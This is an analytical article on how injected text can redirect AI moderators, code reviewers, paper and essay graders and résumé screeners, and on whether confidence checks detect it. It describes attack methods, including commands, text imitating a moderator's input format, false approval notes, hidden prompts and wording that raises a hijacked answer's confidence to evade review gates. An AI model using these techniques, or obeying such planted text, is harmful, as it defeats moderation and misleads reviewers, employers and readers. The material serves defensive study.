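Online platforms and chatbot companies use moderation models to decide whether a post, a user's request or a chatbot's reply breaks their rules. People who write rule-breaking text want it to be judged "safe", so they have a reason to inject instructions into it. How vulnerable a moderator is depends partly on whether its rules are in its weights, in a standard part of its prompt, or in a document that the operator writes and can change at any time.

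### Where the rules are kept

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service for screening text and images, is a fixed-label classifier, with its rules built into its weights and no instruction channel. OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation page lists 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. A program sends only the content and gets back a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The definition of hate covers attacks based on traits such as race or religion, so abuse of chess players counts as harassment instead. Operators cannot edit that definition and can only decide what to do with the scores. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train this kind of classifier on thousands of examples labelled under a policy that the classifier is never given.

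Meta built Llama Guard by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 10,500 labelled prompts and replies (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). Each input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated categories.

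Inan and colleagues wanted the model to use the list of categories in its input, not just the categories it learned in training. In some training examples, they deleted every category that the conversation violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". A violent message was labeled safe if the list left out violence. This trained the model to let text in its input decide the verdict, which makes it adaptable.

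On a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own rules, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original list of categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 when the prompt also had two to four examples per category. OpenAI's own moderation service scored 0.856, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They apply a policy written by the operator instead of a standard list of categories, and they reason about the policy in text before answering. OpenAI's examples are a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* tells operators to put the policy in the system message and the content in the user message. It recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with instructions, definitions,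 criteria and a few borderline examples.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter moderator from Mistral AI that takes its policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence. The operator writes the question and an instruction on how strict to be, and both go into the same message as the content. The program rescales the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to one, uses the rescaled probability of "yes" as a harm score, and flags the content when that score reaches 0.5. To check that the model attends to the question, Calvi and colleagues tested it on texts whose harm differs from the one the question asks about. For instance, a text about kidnapping should get "no" when the question is about physical violence. The F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most violations and most of its flags are correct,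 was 91.3% for Shieldstral on this test and 94.1% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

Calvi and colleagues built Shieldstral by blending the weights of three models, with 10% of the blend coming from an ordinary model trained to follow instructions. Adding this model to a version trained only on public data raised the F1 score on unfamiliar policies from 61.1% to 65.3%, but the gain was only 0.2 points for a version also trained on generated examples. They conclude that general skill at following instructions carries over to moderation. The same skill might also make a moderator more likely to follow instructions in the content it reviews, but they did not test this.

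### What the makers report about injection

Inan and colleagues warn that because Llama Guard is a language model, prompt injection may change or bypass its intended use, but they don't quantify the risk. They hired outside testers, but the concern they describe is that people might use the model as a chatbot and get offensive replies. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), about a compressed version for small devices, includes nearly the same warning and a request that readers report vulnerabilities. Calvi and colleagues list prompt injection among the kinds of harmful content in Shieldstral's training data, but none of their 16 benchmarks tests whether the content it moderates can redirect Shieldstral itself.

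OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test called prompt injection hijacking. The system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user message tries to make it say it anyway. The model passes if it follows the system message. The 20-billion-parameter model scored 0.512, so it apparently gave in to nearly half of the attempts. The larger model scored 0.728.

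OpenAI ran this test to see how the models behave as chatbots, a use it advises against. The models have no policy to apply and no content to judge, and the attacker tries to get a forbidden phrase rather than a particular label, so the result doesn't measure how often injected text changes a moderation verdict. OpenAI also says that obeying the system message over the user matters less for these models because end users should not be talking to them directly.

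That reasoning is sound for secrets in the system message but less convincing for verdicts. In the recommended layout, the user message holds the post under review. The post's author is an outsider who never operates the model, but he can still try to overrule the policy in the system message, much as the tester tried to overrule the ban on "access granted".

Both moderators also did worse than the general models OpenAI made them from, which scored 0.639 and 0.780. In a related test, the user tries to make the model say a phrase that the developer's message forbids. The smaller general model scored 0.661 on this test, and what must be the smaller moderator scored 0.439, although the column heading names the larger one. OpenAI says that more research is needed to explain the drop. Training these models to follow a written policy did not make them better at protecting other written instructions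 from the user.

### Direct commands against five moderators

Kanwat, an independent researcher, tested Shieldstral, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the smallest Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on their intended task of flagging harmful text. The October 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed. Kanwat drew 600 harmful and 600 harmless texts from public datasets, or 200 of each for gpt-oss-safeguard, which Kanwat chose to run through a paid service. The attacker could add text to a harmful request but had to leave the request itself intact and readable. An attack succeeded if the moderator flagged the original request but cleared the altered version.

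The table gives percentages. The command column shows results for the most successful of several texts that simply told the moderator what to do. The last column combines the texts the moderator missed with those the command cleared.

| Moderator | Harmful texts missed with no attack | Harmless texts flagged | Flagged texts cleared by a command | All harmful texts let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
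| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 10.7 | 27.8 | 0.7 | 11.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 37.7 | 15.8 | 2.9 | 39.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 43.5 | 12.0 | 6.2 | 47.0 |
| Shieldstral (3B) | 50.0 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 53.5 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 72.0 | 2.8 | 20.2 | 77.7 |

Direct commands cleared at most 7.0% of flagged texts on four of the five moderators, but 20.2% on ShieldGemma. Kanwat had predicted before the test that the rate would not exceed 10% on any of them. The higher rate may not mean that ShieldGemma is more likely to follow commands, because Kanwat takes other experiments in the preprint to suggest that added text tends to lower its harm score largely regardless of what the text says.

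Text that imitated a moderator's own input format was far more effective, causing each of the five moderators to clear at least 93% of the flagged texts.

Commands also did poorly in Li and colleagues' tests, where none got a harmful request past any of the eight systems. But the success rate also depends on how sure the moderator was to begin with. In a separate test on Shieldstral, Kanwat used only requests with a harm score above 0.9, and an order to disregard the preceding text got none of the 75 past the moderator. The 7.0% in the table comes from a set that includes every request scoring 0.5 or more, so it has borderline cases that a small change in score can flip. On gpt-oss-safeguard, an order to give the answer that means "no violation" cleared 6 of 30 requests (20%) in an early check, compared with 6.2% for the strongest command in the main test. With only 30 requests, the true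 rate could plausibly be between 10% and 37%.

False claims about the verdict were less effective here than against gpt-6-luna. Kanwat tried four on Shieldstral, including a note of approval from a safety team and a made-up result from an earlier check. They cleared between 6% and 19% of 200 flagged texts, while a false review note redirected gpt-6-luna in 68% of its cases. The tasks may explain much of this difference, since false claims work best when the rest of the text leaves the answer open. Many of Kanwat's harmful requests are blatant, and a note of approval does not make a request for dangerous instructions look less dangerous.

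Llama Guard 3 was instead vulnerable to harmless text added after a request, with no command or claim in it. With this text added, it cleared 41.2% of the texts it had flagged, compared with 4.3% for Shieldstral. Kanwat points out that Llama Guard 3's prompt asks for a verdict on the last user message only, so the task description may direct the model towards the end of its input. Testing Llama Guard 3 with commands alone would give a success rate of about 3% and miss this much simpler attack.

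### Why the miss rate belongs beside the success rate

All these success rates exclude the harmful texts that the moderator missed without any attack. The 20% rate on ShieldGemma and the 0.7% rate on Qwen3Guard are therefore calculated from very different numbers of texts.

Of the 600 harmful texts, ShieldGemma flagged 168 and missed 432. The command cleared about 34 of the 168, so about 466 of the 600 got through in all. Qwen3Guard flagged 536 and missed 64, and the command cleared about 4 more, for a total of about 68. Somebody posting harmful requests to a site protected by ShieldGemma would gain little from learning about injection, because most of his posts would pass as they were. If $m$ is the miss rate and $b$ the success rate on flagged texts, the share that gets through is

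$$m+(1-m)\,b.$$

An attack with $b=1$ would have a 100% success rate on both models, but it could add only 28 percentage points on ShieldGemma and 89 on Qwen3Guard, because an attack on the better detector can remove more protection. The formula assumes that the attacker doesn't alter requests that would pass anyway.

A low miss rate can also be misleading, since a moderator that flagged everything would miss nothing. Qwen3Guard flagged 27.8% of the harmless texts, ten times the rate of ShieldGemma, partly because Kanwat counted its middle verdict, "controversial", as a flag. When a moderator flags very readily, an attacker has to lower its harm score further to clear a text, so some of Qwen3Guard's resistance to commands may come from the same over-flagging that annoys legitimate users.

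The miss rates also depend on the policy. Kanwat collected harmful texts from six datasets that define harm differently and ran the main test with one default policy per moderator. A text that breaks its dataset's rules but not the moderator's policy counts as a miss when the moderator lets it through. Shieldstral missed half of the texts. On a single dataset, a model that misses half of the violations cannot reach an F1 score above 67%, even if it never flags a harmless text, yet Calvi and colleagues report an average of 84.9% on their own text benchmarks. They expect operators to fit the instruction to each dataset, so mismatched policies could account for some of the gap. The miss rates in the table are therefore specific to Kanwat's mix of texts and policies, and operators would need to measure both rates on their own posts, under their own rules.

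### Posts that only quote an attack

People who warn others about prompt injection usually have to quote it. Willison's 2022 posts included the attacks they described, and a bug report or a computer security lesson plan may do the same. A moderator might flag such a post as an attack. It might also follow the quoted instruction by mistake, but this does little harm if the post is innocent, because the quoted instruction is normally to answer "safe", which is the correct verdict.

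Whether a quoted injection breaks the rules depends on the policy. Many policies do not mention injection, but some operators want to catch it. Groq, a company that hosts models for others, offers a sample policy that tells gpt-oss-safeguard to flag attempts to manipulate, override or bypass system instructions. Under a policy like this, the moderator has to use the surrounding text to tell an attempt from a report of one, because the incriminating sentence may be identical in both.

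Operators who write their own policy can state that distinction in it. The guidelines of Inan and colleagues forbid statements that encourage or assist a crime, and their example prompt separately lists what a speaker may do, including discuss the subject. Similarly, OpenAI's sample policy on dangerous challenges among teenagers allows safety advice, critical discussion and news reports that lack enough detail to copy, so a user may ask why a particular challenge is dangerous. OpenAI's sample spam policy labels each text twice, for whether it is spam and whether it is a request for the model to write spam. A policy on injection could likewise have one label for text that contains an injection and another for text that uses it on the reader.

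The moderation endpoint offers no way to add such an exemption. OpenAI warns that even a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than as automatic blocking decisions.

Exemptions also help attackers. If a policy allows injected text in quotations or lessons, an attacker can present an injection as either one, and the moderator must judge whether the framing is sincere. None of the tests described here measured how often this works.

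Kanwat did not test posts that discuss injection either, but did test some similar text. One set contained 500 harmless texts laid out as forms, chat logs, lists of questions or computer data, which can resemble attacks. Shieldstral flagged 5.8% of them, compared with 5.9% of ordinary harmless texts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 23.4%, compared with 16.9% of ordinary ones. Both moderators did much worse on a benchmark of harmless requests chosen because models tend to reject them. Shieldstral flagged 51.5% of those and Llama Guard 3 flagged 40.5%, so neither is reliable when harmless text sounds dangerous.

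Kanwat also attached the format-imitating text to 150 harmless items, which is roughly what a post that quotes an attack looks like. Shieldstral flagged 0.2% of them, far below its usual rate on harmless text. This is probably because the attack worked and pushed verdicts towards "safe", which happened to be correct for these items. Making a moderator resistant can remove this accidental leniency. After Kanwat trained Llama Guard 3 against the attack, it flagged 22.5% of such items, up from 2.4%.

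Pattern matching is even worse. A simple program that looked for strings typical of the attack flagged 54.8% of the 500 harmless texts with structured layouts.

Even modest error rates matter on sites where people often discuss injection. Suppose 1,000 posts on a security forum contain injected text, of which 10 are attacks and 990 are quotations. A moderator that catches all 10 attacks and wrongly flags 6% of the quotations will flag about 59 innocent posts, so only about one flag in seven is correct. At the pattern-matching program's error rate, it would flag over 540 innocent posts. The forum's operator could send flagged posts to a person for review instead of deleting them, as the gpt-oss-safeguard user guide recommends for ambiguous cases, but that takes reviewers' time.

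## Has injected text changed verdicts in real use?

People who plant text for a model rarely admit it, and companies rarely publish their classifiers' verdicts. Researchers usually learn of an attempt when somebody finds the text in a script, a manuscript or a résumé. The discovery shows that an author tried to influence a model, but not that the attempt worked. Researchers have often compared verdicts with and without injected text in controlled tests, but hardly ever on the deployed system the author targeted.

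### Scripts with notes to AI reviewers

Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites, lets customers run small programs called Workers on its network. In March 2026 its threat intelligence team was investigating a surge of Workers that tunnelled internet traffic through proxies. One script contained thousands of lines of comments, which computers skip when running a program. The comments addressed AI code reviewers and claimed, in several languages including Croatian and Estonian, that the code was legitimate and safe. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) reports no verdict from the company's own screening, so it documents only an attempt.

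The team then tested excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, where the comments mostly backfired, making the cheaper models more likely to flag the code. In a larger experiment, the team used 100 Workers that Cloudflare had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them used for phishing. It scattered between 1 and 1,000 comments through each script and asked seven models whether the script was malicious, making 18,400 calls in all. Cloudflare does not name the models. The table gives the percentage of scripts each model flagged.

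| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67 | 67 | 76 |
| Frontier 2 | 61 | 64 | 68 |
| Frontier 3 | 62 | 67 | 75 |
| Cheaper 1 | 90 | 67 | 72 |
| Cheaper 2 | 65 | 75 | 91 |
| Cheaper 3 | 72 | 67 | 68 |
| Cheaper 4 | 59 | 65 | 72 |

With 20 comments, one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, too large a drop to put down to chance. That model had been the best detector, and it fell to the level of the others. No other model lost more than five points, and four of the seven flagged more scripts than with no comments. The average over the seven models fell only from 68.0% to 67.4%. With 1,000 comments, five models flagged more scripts than with none, apparently because so many assurances looked suspicious.

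Cloudflare emphasizes the comments' share of the file. The models flagged 53.3% of scripts when comments made up less than 1% of the file, compared with 67.3% without comments. When comments made up more than a quarter, the models flagged about 98%. Cloudflare concludes that a few inconspicuous comments work best.

However, the share depends on file size as well as the number of comments. Twenty 100-character comments make up 2% of a 100-kilobyte script but less than 0.1% of a 3-megabyte one. The group below 1% therefore probably contains most of the large files, which the models tended to miss anyway. Cloudflare also breaks down the percentage of scripts flagged by file size, which makes it possible to compare scripts of similar size.

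| File size | Scripts | No comments | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1 | 99.0 |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8 | 63.6 |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6 | 12.3 |

Among files of similar size, adding 20 comments changed detection by between −7 and +5 percentage points, and the seven-point fall is based on three scripts. File size changed detection by more than 80 points, so most of the drop to 53.3% is probably due to size, not the comments. The pooled figures also have a small discrepancy, because 18,400 calls on 23 versions of each of 100 scripts would cover eight models, but Cloudflare lists seven.

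The models' input limits ranged from 376 kilobytes to 2.8 megabytes, so none could read all of a file over 3 megabytes, and the team had to shorten 47 scripts to fit. If the missing part held the harmful lines, "benign" was a fair verdict on what remained. Even when a script fits, a few harmful lines can be hard to spot among thousands of lines of ordinary library code. An attacker can therefore use a large file to evade detection without writing anything to the model.

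The 1,000-comment versions also made two of the frontier models sometimes return garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict, a failure that the detection rates don't include. A program that blocks a script only on a clear "malicious" verdict would have let the script run in those cases.

### Claims that the model can check

False assurances could also reach the models that companies use to check code for security flaws before release. In the preprint *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) imagines an insider who adds a comment saying that the security team has already audited the code. Thornton tests this on 100 code samples in three programming languages. Each sample has eight versions, including one without comments and others with comments such as false claims of authority or misleading technical explanations. The eight models tested include Claude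 Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B.

Over 9,366 trials, the misleading comments had only small effects on how accurately the models detected flaws, and none was statistically significant (all p > 0.21). With 100 samples, the experiment cannot rule out an effect of a few percentage points, but it does rule out anything like the 68% success rate of the false review note on gpt-6-luna, at least for these models and this task.

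*Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the following month, reports much larger effects. It tested whether models favour readings of code that fit what they have been led to expect. In controlled tests, describing code as free of bugs lowered detection by 16 to 93 percentage points. The two preprints used different code and wording, so it is too early to say whether AI code reviewers are easily misled by such claims. Neither measures how often people plant them in real projects.

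A planted claim should matter more when the model cannot check it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from digital forensics, the examination of seized computers and phones. The person under investigation wrote much of the material that the model reads, and has a motive to mislead it. The researchers put photographs of rhinoceroses on a made-up disk image, along with a note, styled as the output of an automated picture classifier, that labelled the animals triceratops. Three small models running on a local computer adopted the false label.

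Those models could read the note but could not see the photographs, because their software gave them only text. When the researchers added a tool for viewing the photographs, one of two models reported that the note contradicted them. The other still followed the note.

The researchers acknowledge that this was a proof of concept without success rates. The notes worked less often on larger models. In many runs the attack failed because the model never opened the file containing the note. An injection in a real investigation would face the same obstacle, since the note would be in one of hundreds of thousands of files.

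### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

Some researchers who review papers for journals and conferences now paste them into a chatbot, and some authors have hidden instructions for the chatbot in their papers. On 1 July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to a later summary by Nair for Enago, a company that sells services to academic authors. The instructions were in white or tiny type that a human reader would not notice.

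Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for the telltale phrases six days later and found 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. Ten contained an order to write only a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the review, listing strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Much of the wording was identical across papers, which suggests that authors copied it from each other.

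Lin calls 18 a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses prompts worded differently, and authors can add a prompt to the version they submit and delete it before posting the paper. He found no hidden prompts on four other preprint servers or in published papers through Google Scholar. The practice may have been confined to computer science, or authors in other fields may have been more careful to remove the prompts.

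One author planned to withdraw his paper. Another defended the prompt as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a trap needs only a neutral instruction, such as one to review a different paper, whereas all the prompts he found would have benefited the author.

None of this shows that a hidden prompt got a paper accepted. For that to happen, the reviewer must use a model, the software must extract the hidden text, the model must follow it, and the reviewer must pass on the result. Lin cites an estimate that AI tools had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT appeared, so it is plausible that a reviewer would use a model and pass on its output. Whether the model follows the hidden text depends on what the reviewer asks for. In Lin's test, hidden prompts made no difference when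 he explicitly asked the model for criticism.

Controlled experiments suggest that injected text has much more influence when the request is less specific. In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) ran 5,600 tests on papers from two machine learning conferences, all published before November 2022, so chatbots could not have written them. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the start of a paper had more influence than later ones.

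These percentages, from a preprint, measure how often the chatbots followed instructions, not how often a verdict changed. The tests also covered instructions that a conference organiser might plant, such as one to put a watermark in the review. Torrielli and colleagues do report that hidden text could reliably steer a review's tone and recommendation. They used the same chatbots that real reviewers use, so the experiment is closer to practice than most, but nobody's paper depended on the outcome.

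Hidden text can do more than make a model's recommendation more favourable. *Invisible Text Injection* (Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 test on medical manuscripts in which hidden text also made three commercial models significantly worse at noticing scientific flaws. A reviewer who ignored the model's recommendation and used only its list of problems could still miss something important.

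The best evidence that hidden text affects models in real use comes from conference organisers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that hidden prompts caught hundreds of reviewers misusing language models for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In one kind of trap that Lin describes, a hidden instruction tells the model to use unusual characters, such as Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, and the organisers search the submitted reviews for them.

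Hidden text in real PDFs reached the models that real reviewers were using, and in hundreds of cases it changed what the models wrote. But unlike an order to praise a weak paper, an instruction to leave a mark doesn't conflict with the reviewer's request, so a model might follow one and not the other. The number caught also doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out reviewers whose models ignored the hidden instruction and those who rewrote the output before submitting it.

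### AI graders

Essay grading faces the same problem, but the largest controlled test mostly found no effect on grades. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had models grade 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers on a ten-point scale, with and without added text ordering the model to award full marks. The added text was either a sentence or a long paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. They repeated every combination ten times, for roughly 40,000 grading trials.

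Across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the leading models at the time, the injections raised grades by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of ten. Most of the increase came from Gemini 3 Pro's grades for the research papers. The long paragraph raised those grades by more than 10 points when it was at the beginning or in the middle, and had no effect at the end. The injections raised grades from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 points on average, and text at the end had the largest effect.

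These results differ widely from those of Torrielli and colleagues, and several differences between the experiments could explain why. Wanjura and colleagues gave their models a rubric with five criteria and measured the change in the score. The rubric gave the models a definite task, much as Lin did when he asked his model for criticism. Torrielli and colleagues used chatbots and recorded whether the hidden instruction was visible in the output.

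Wanjura and colleagues also tested only orders, the kind of injected text that was least effective against several decision models of 2026. They did not try, for example, a false statement that another examiner had already marked the essay. Their result is reassuring about orders, but the leading models commented on the injection in only 1.4% of trials, so a teacher reading the feedback would seldom learn that a student had tried one.

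### Hidden text in résumés

The best count of attempts in any field comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ, dating from 2019 to 2025, for text that a human reader would not see. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether the applicant had hidden the text to manipulate the screening. This flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

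A manual check suggested that 86% of the flags were correct, which would bring the total down to about 1,750. Zhang and colleagues still call 1% a lower bound, since the program may miss hidden text. To look for misses, they read 100 résumés that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text. That sample is small for such a rare event. If 3% of the passed résumés had contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still have contained none about one time in twenty.

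The 1% figure also overstates how many applicants were giving orders to a model. Between 90% and 96% of the flagged résumés, depending on the dataset, contained only hidden professional content, such as a list of programming tools or requirements copied from the job advertisement. These percentages imply that about 140 résumés in the whole collection, or one in 1,400, had hidden instructions.

Hidden keywords are older than language models. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés contained hidden text before 2024, presumably to match keyword searches by software. These keywords resemble the "good words" that spammers add to their emails. A screening model may well count them as evidence of skill, but it would do the same if they were visible. Hiding them deceives the human recruiter, who can't see them and ask about them.

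In that dataset the rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a press account of the study, gives a simpler version, in which at least 1% of résumés contained hidden instructions and the trend was accelerating quickly. Zhang and colleagues' abstract also describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. The number of such résumés did continue to grow through 2025 in the more recent of their two datasets, because hireEZ was receiving more applications overall.

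Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the injected text worked, because the résumés came without hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test injections on live systems, where the tests might have harmed real applicants. They suspect that simply demanding to be hired often has no effect, because screening software first sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and the demand doesn't fit any of them.

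In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments to measure how injecting subtle self-promotion, which added no qualifications, affected rankings. It reliably moved an applicant up the ranking when the résumés were of similar quality and few applicants used it, but the advantage quickly shrank as more of them did. If about one résumé in a hundred contains hidden text, most employers will have few such applicants for any one job. The résumés for a job will less often be of similar quality, except perhaps among the finalists, whom people usually judge anyway.

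Claims of success in real hiring are anecdotal so far. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (August 2026) retells a Reddit post by an applicant who said that, after months without success, he hid an instruction to recommend him in tiny white text. He reported an interview within 24 hours and two more scheduled that week. The instruction he quoted matches word for word an example that Zhang and colleagues had published in May from their collection, so either the wording circulates among applicants or somebody took it from the paper. The blog's author says nobody knows whether the hidden text led to the interviews.

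## Can a program tell that its classifier has been redirected?

A program can stop goal hijacking by rejecting any answer that isn't a permitted label, but this check misses a hijacked verdict because the attacker's label is also permitted. The remaining places to look for signs of a hijack are the probabilities returned with the answer and the text being judged.

### Reading the model's own confidence

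A confidence gate sends an answer to review when $p_{\max}$, the probability the model gives to its chosen label, falls below a threshold. This could catch a redirected classifier if the false note and the article itself pull the model toward different labels and leave it less sure than usual. In the sports example, $p_{\max}$ fell from 1.00 to 0.80 when the model changed its answer to world news.

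Yao and colleagues, whose news experiments supplied that example, tested the idea with a score they call low confidence, $1-p_{\max}$. A program can compute it without knowing which label the attacker wants. They first checked whether hijacked answers score higher than clean ones, using a standard measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If $S_h$ is the score of a randomly chosen hijack and $S_c$ the score of a randomly chosen clean answer, then

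$$\text{AUROC}=P(S_h>S_c)+\tfrac12P(S_h=S_c).$$

A value of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means every hijack scores higher than every clean answer. The clean answers came from the same articles as the hijacks, in the same proportions, so that hijacks would not rank higher merely because their articles were harder.

Across the five kinds of injected text, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.90 on gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Flash and the inference-based encoder. On open-bosun, the system that injected text redirected most often, it was 0.55, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

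### From a ranking to an alarm

A program needs a threshold as well as a ranking, and every alarm on an honest article costs a reviewer's time. Yao and colleagues allowed at most 5% of clean answers to raise an alarm. They sent $n=100$ clean calibration articles to each model, sorted the low-confidence scores from smallest to largest, and set the threshold at the score in position

$$k=\lceil 0.95(n-1)\rceil+1=96.$$

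At most four of the 100 calibration scores exceed the 96th smallest. If new clean articles resemble the calibration articles, each has at most a 5 in 101 chance of raising an alarm.

A confidence score can have a high AUROC even when a gate based on it catches no hijacks. Suppose that 94 of the 100 clean articles get a top probability of 0.99 or more, and the other six get 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. The rule sets the threshold at 0.70, so the last four articles raise false alarms. If every hijack has a top probability of 0.80, each one is less confident than 94 of the 100 clean answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. But 0.80 is above the threshold, so the gate doesn't catch any of them.

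The real models behaved much like this. They were nearly certain of most of their answers on clean inputs, and on the three commercially served models the threshold was a top probability between 0.62 and 0.70, so the sports article filed as world news at 0.80 would have passed. The table gives percentages for 200 new articles, with the false editors' note alone and with a sentence added to call the label certain and request full probability.

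| Model | Injected text | Eligible articles hijacked | Hijacks the gate missed | Eligible articles hijacked without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | False note | 60 | 67 | 40 |
| gpt-6-luna | Note claiming certainty | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| Kimi-K3 | False note | 27 | 51 | 14 |
| Kimi-K3 | Note claiming certainty | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | False note | 21 | 70 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Note claiming certainty | 100 | 100 | 100 |

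Of 1,000 articles that gpt-6-luna would not give the attacker's label on its own, it files 600 under the attacker's topic when the false note is attached. The gate stops about 200 of these, and the other 400 or so go into the wrong section without an alarm. If the note also includes a claim of certainty, the model misfiles about 990 articles and the gate stops about 10. On 1,000 articles without the false note, the same gate sends about 40 to a reviewer unnecessarily.

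The figures for the plain note are rough because they rest on about 40 to 113 hijacks per model and on a threshold set by a handful of unusual clean articles. When Yao and colleagues resampled the articles, the plausible range for the share of hijacks missed on Kimi-K3 alone was 21% to 67%. Across four separate runs, the gate missed between 42% and 76% of the plain note's hijacks. They had not planned to measure the missed share before collecting the data. The evidence that the gate fails against the claim of certainty is much firmer, with 92% to 100% of hijacks missed in both runs that tested it.

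The ranking and the gate may not be directly comparable, because they used different clean answers. The calibration articles were separate from the hijacked ones. Yao and colleagues also tried a threshold set on the clean answers used for the ranking, but it still missed 36% to 98% of the plain note's hijacks, depending on the model and the run, and 84% to 100% of those from the note claiming certainty.

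### An attacker who asks for confidence

The added sentence also makes each hijack look more like an ordinary answer. On gpt-6-luna, the median top probability of a hijack rose from 0.68 with the plain note to 0.96 with the claim of certainty. On the other two models it rose to 0.99. Clean answers were even closer to 1.00, so low confidence still helped distinguish hijacks from them, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79. But the gap was often only a few hundredths, and the hijacks' confidence was far above any threshold that would spare honest articles.

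Yao and colleagues also added a request for a specific probability, from 0.5 to 1.0, to the note. On the 83 articles where gpt-6-luna gave the attacker's label at every requested value, the median probability of that label rose from 0.72 to 0.98 as the requested value increased. The attacker therefore has some control over the probability that the gate uses.

Accepting more false alarms helps little. When a search had tuned the injected wording to each model, a gate set to allow false alarms on 10% of clean inputs still let 99% to 100% of eligible attacks on the served models succeed without an alarm. On open-bosun, answers hijacked by the tuned text had a median top probability of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for clean answers to the same articles, so a gate there would flag the clean articles first.

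Low confidence is also a weaker sign of redirection on tasks where the classifier is often unsure anyway. On the easy task of sorting encyclopedia entries, its AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00 for the served models. On the overlapping Yahoo Answers categories, it fell to 0.75 for gpt-6-luna, 0.65 for Kimi-K3 and 0.57 for Qwen3.8-Flash. The signal was thus strongest on a task where injected text seldom redirected two of the three models. Yao and colleagues did not test the gate on either task.

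Two other 2026 preprints report similar weaknesses. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu and colleagues let a program act only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. On questions that a commercial model answered correctly and confidently without an attack, 13.8% of attacked requests still ended in a wrong automatic action. Azizi and colleagues tested small encoders as gates for AI agents and found that reviewing the least confident 5% of clean traffic lowered the average rate at which attacks got through only from 60.1% to 56.7%. The encoders were no less confident in a reversed decision than in the original, so a confidence gate had little to detect.

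### Asking for a second opinion

A program could also ask the model a second question and look for a contradiction. Yao and colleagues did this with the yes-or-no question from the sports example, scoring the gap between the probability of "yes" and the top probability. On the news articles, this was never detectably better than low confidence, and it requires an extra question. On the Yahoo task, it ranked hijacks better than low confidence did for one model, Qwen3.8-Flash.

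They then tested two more independent checks against the note claiming certainty. Another of the three served models, given the same altered article, also chose the attacker's label on 99% to 100% of the hijacks. Asking the hijacked model again, with the question reworded and the options shuffled and renamed, produced the attacker's label on 100% of them. Both checks fail because the second reading includes the same false note as the first.

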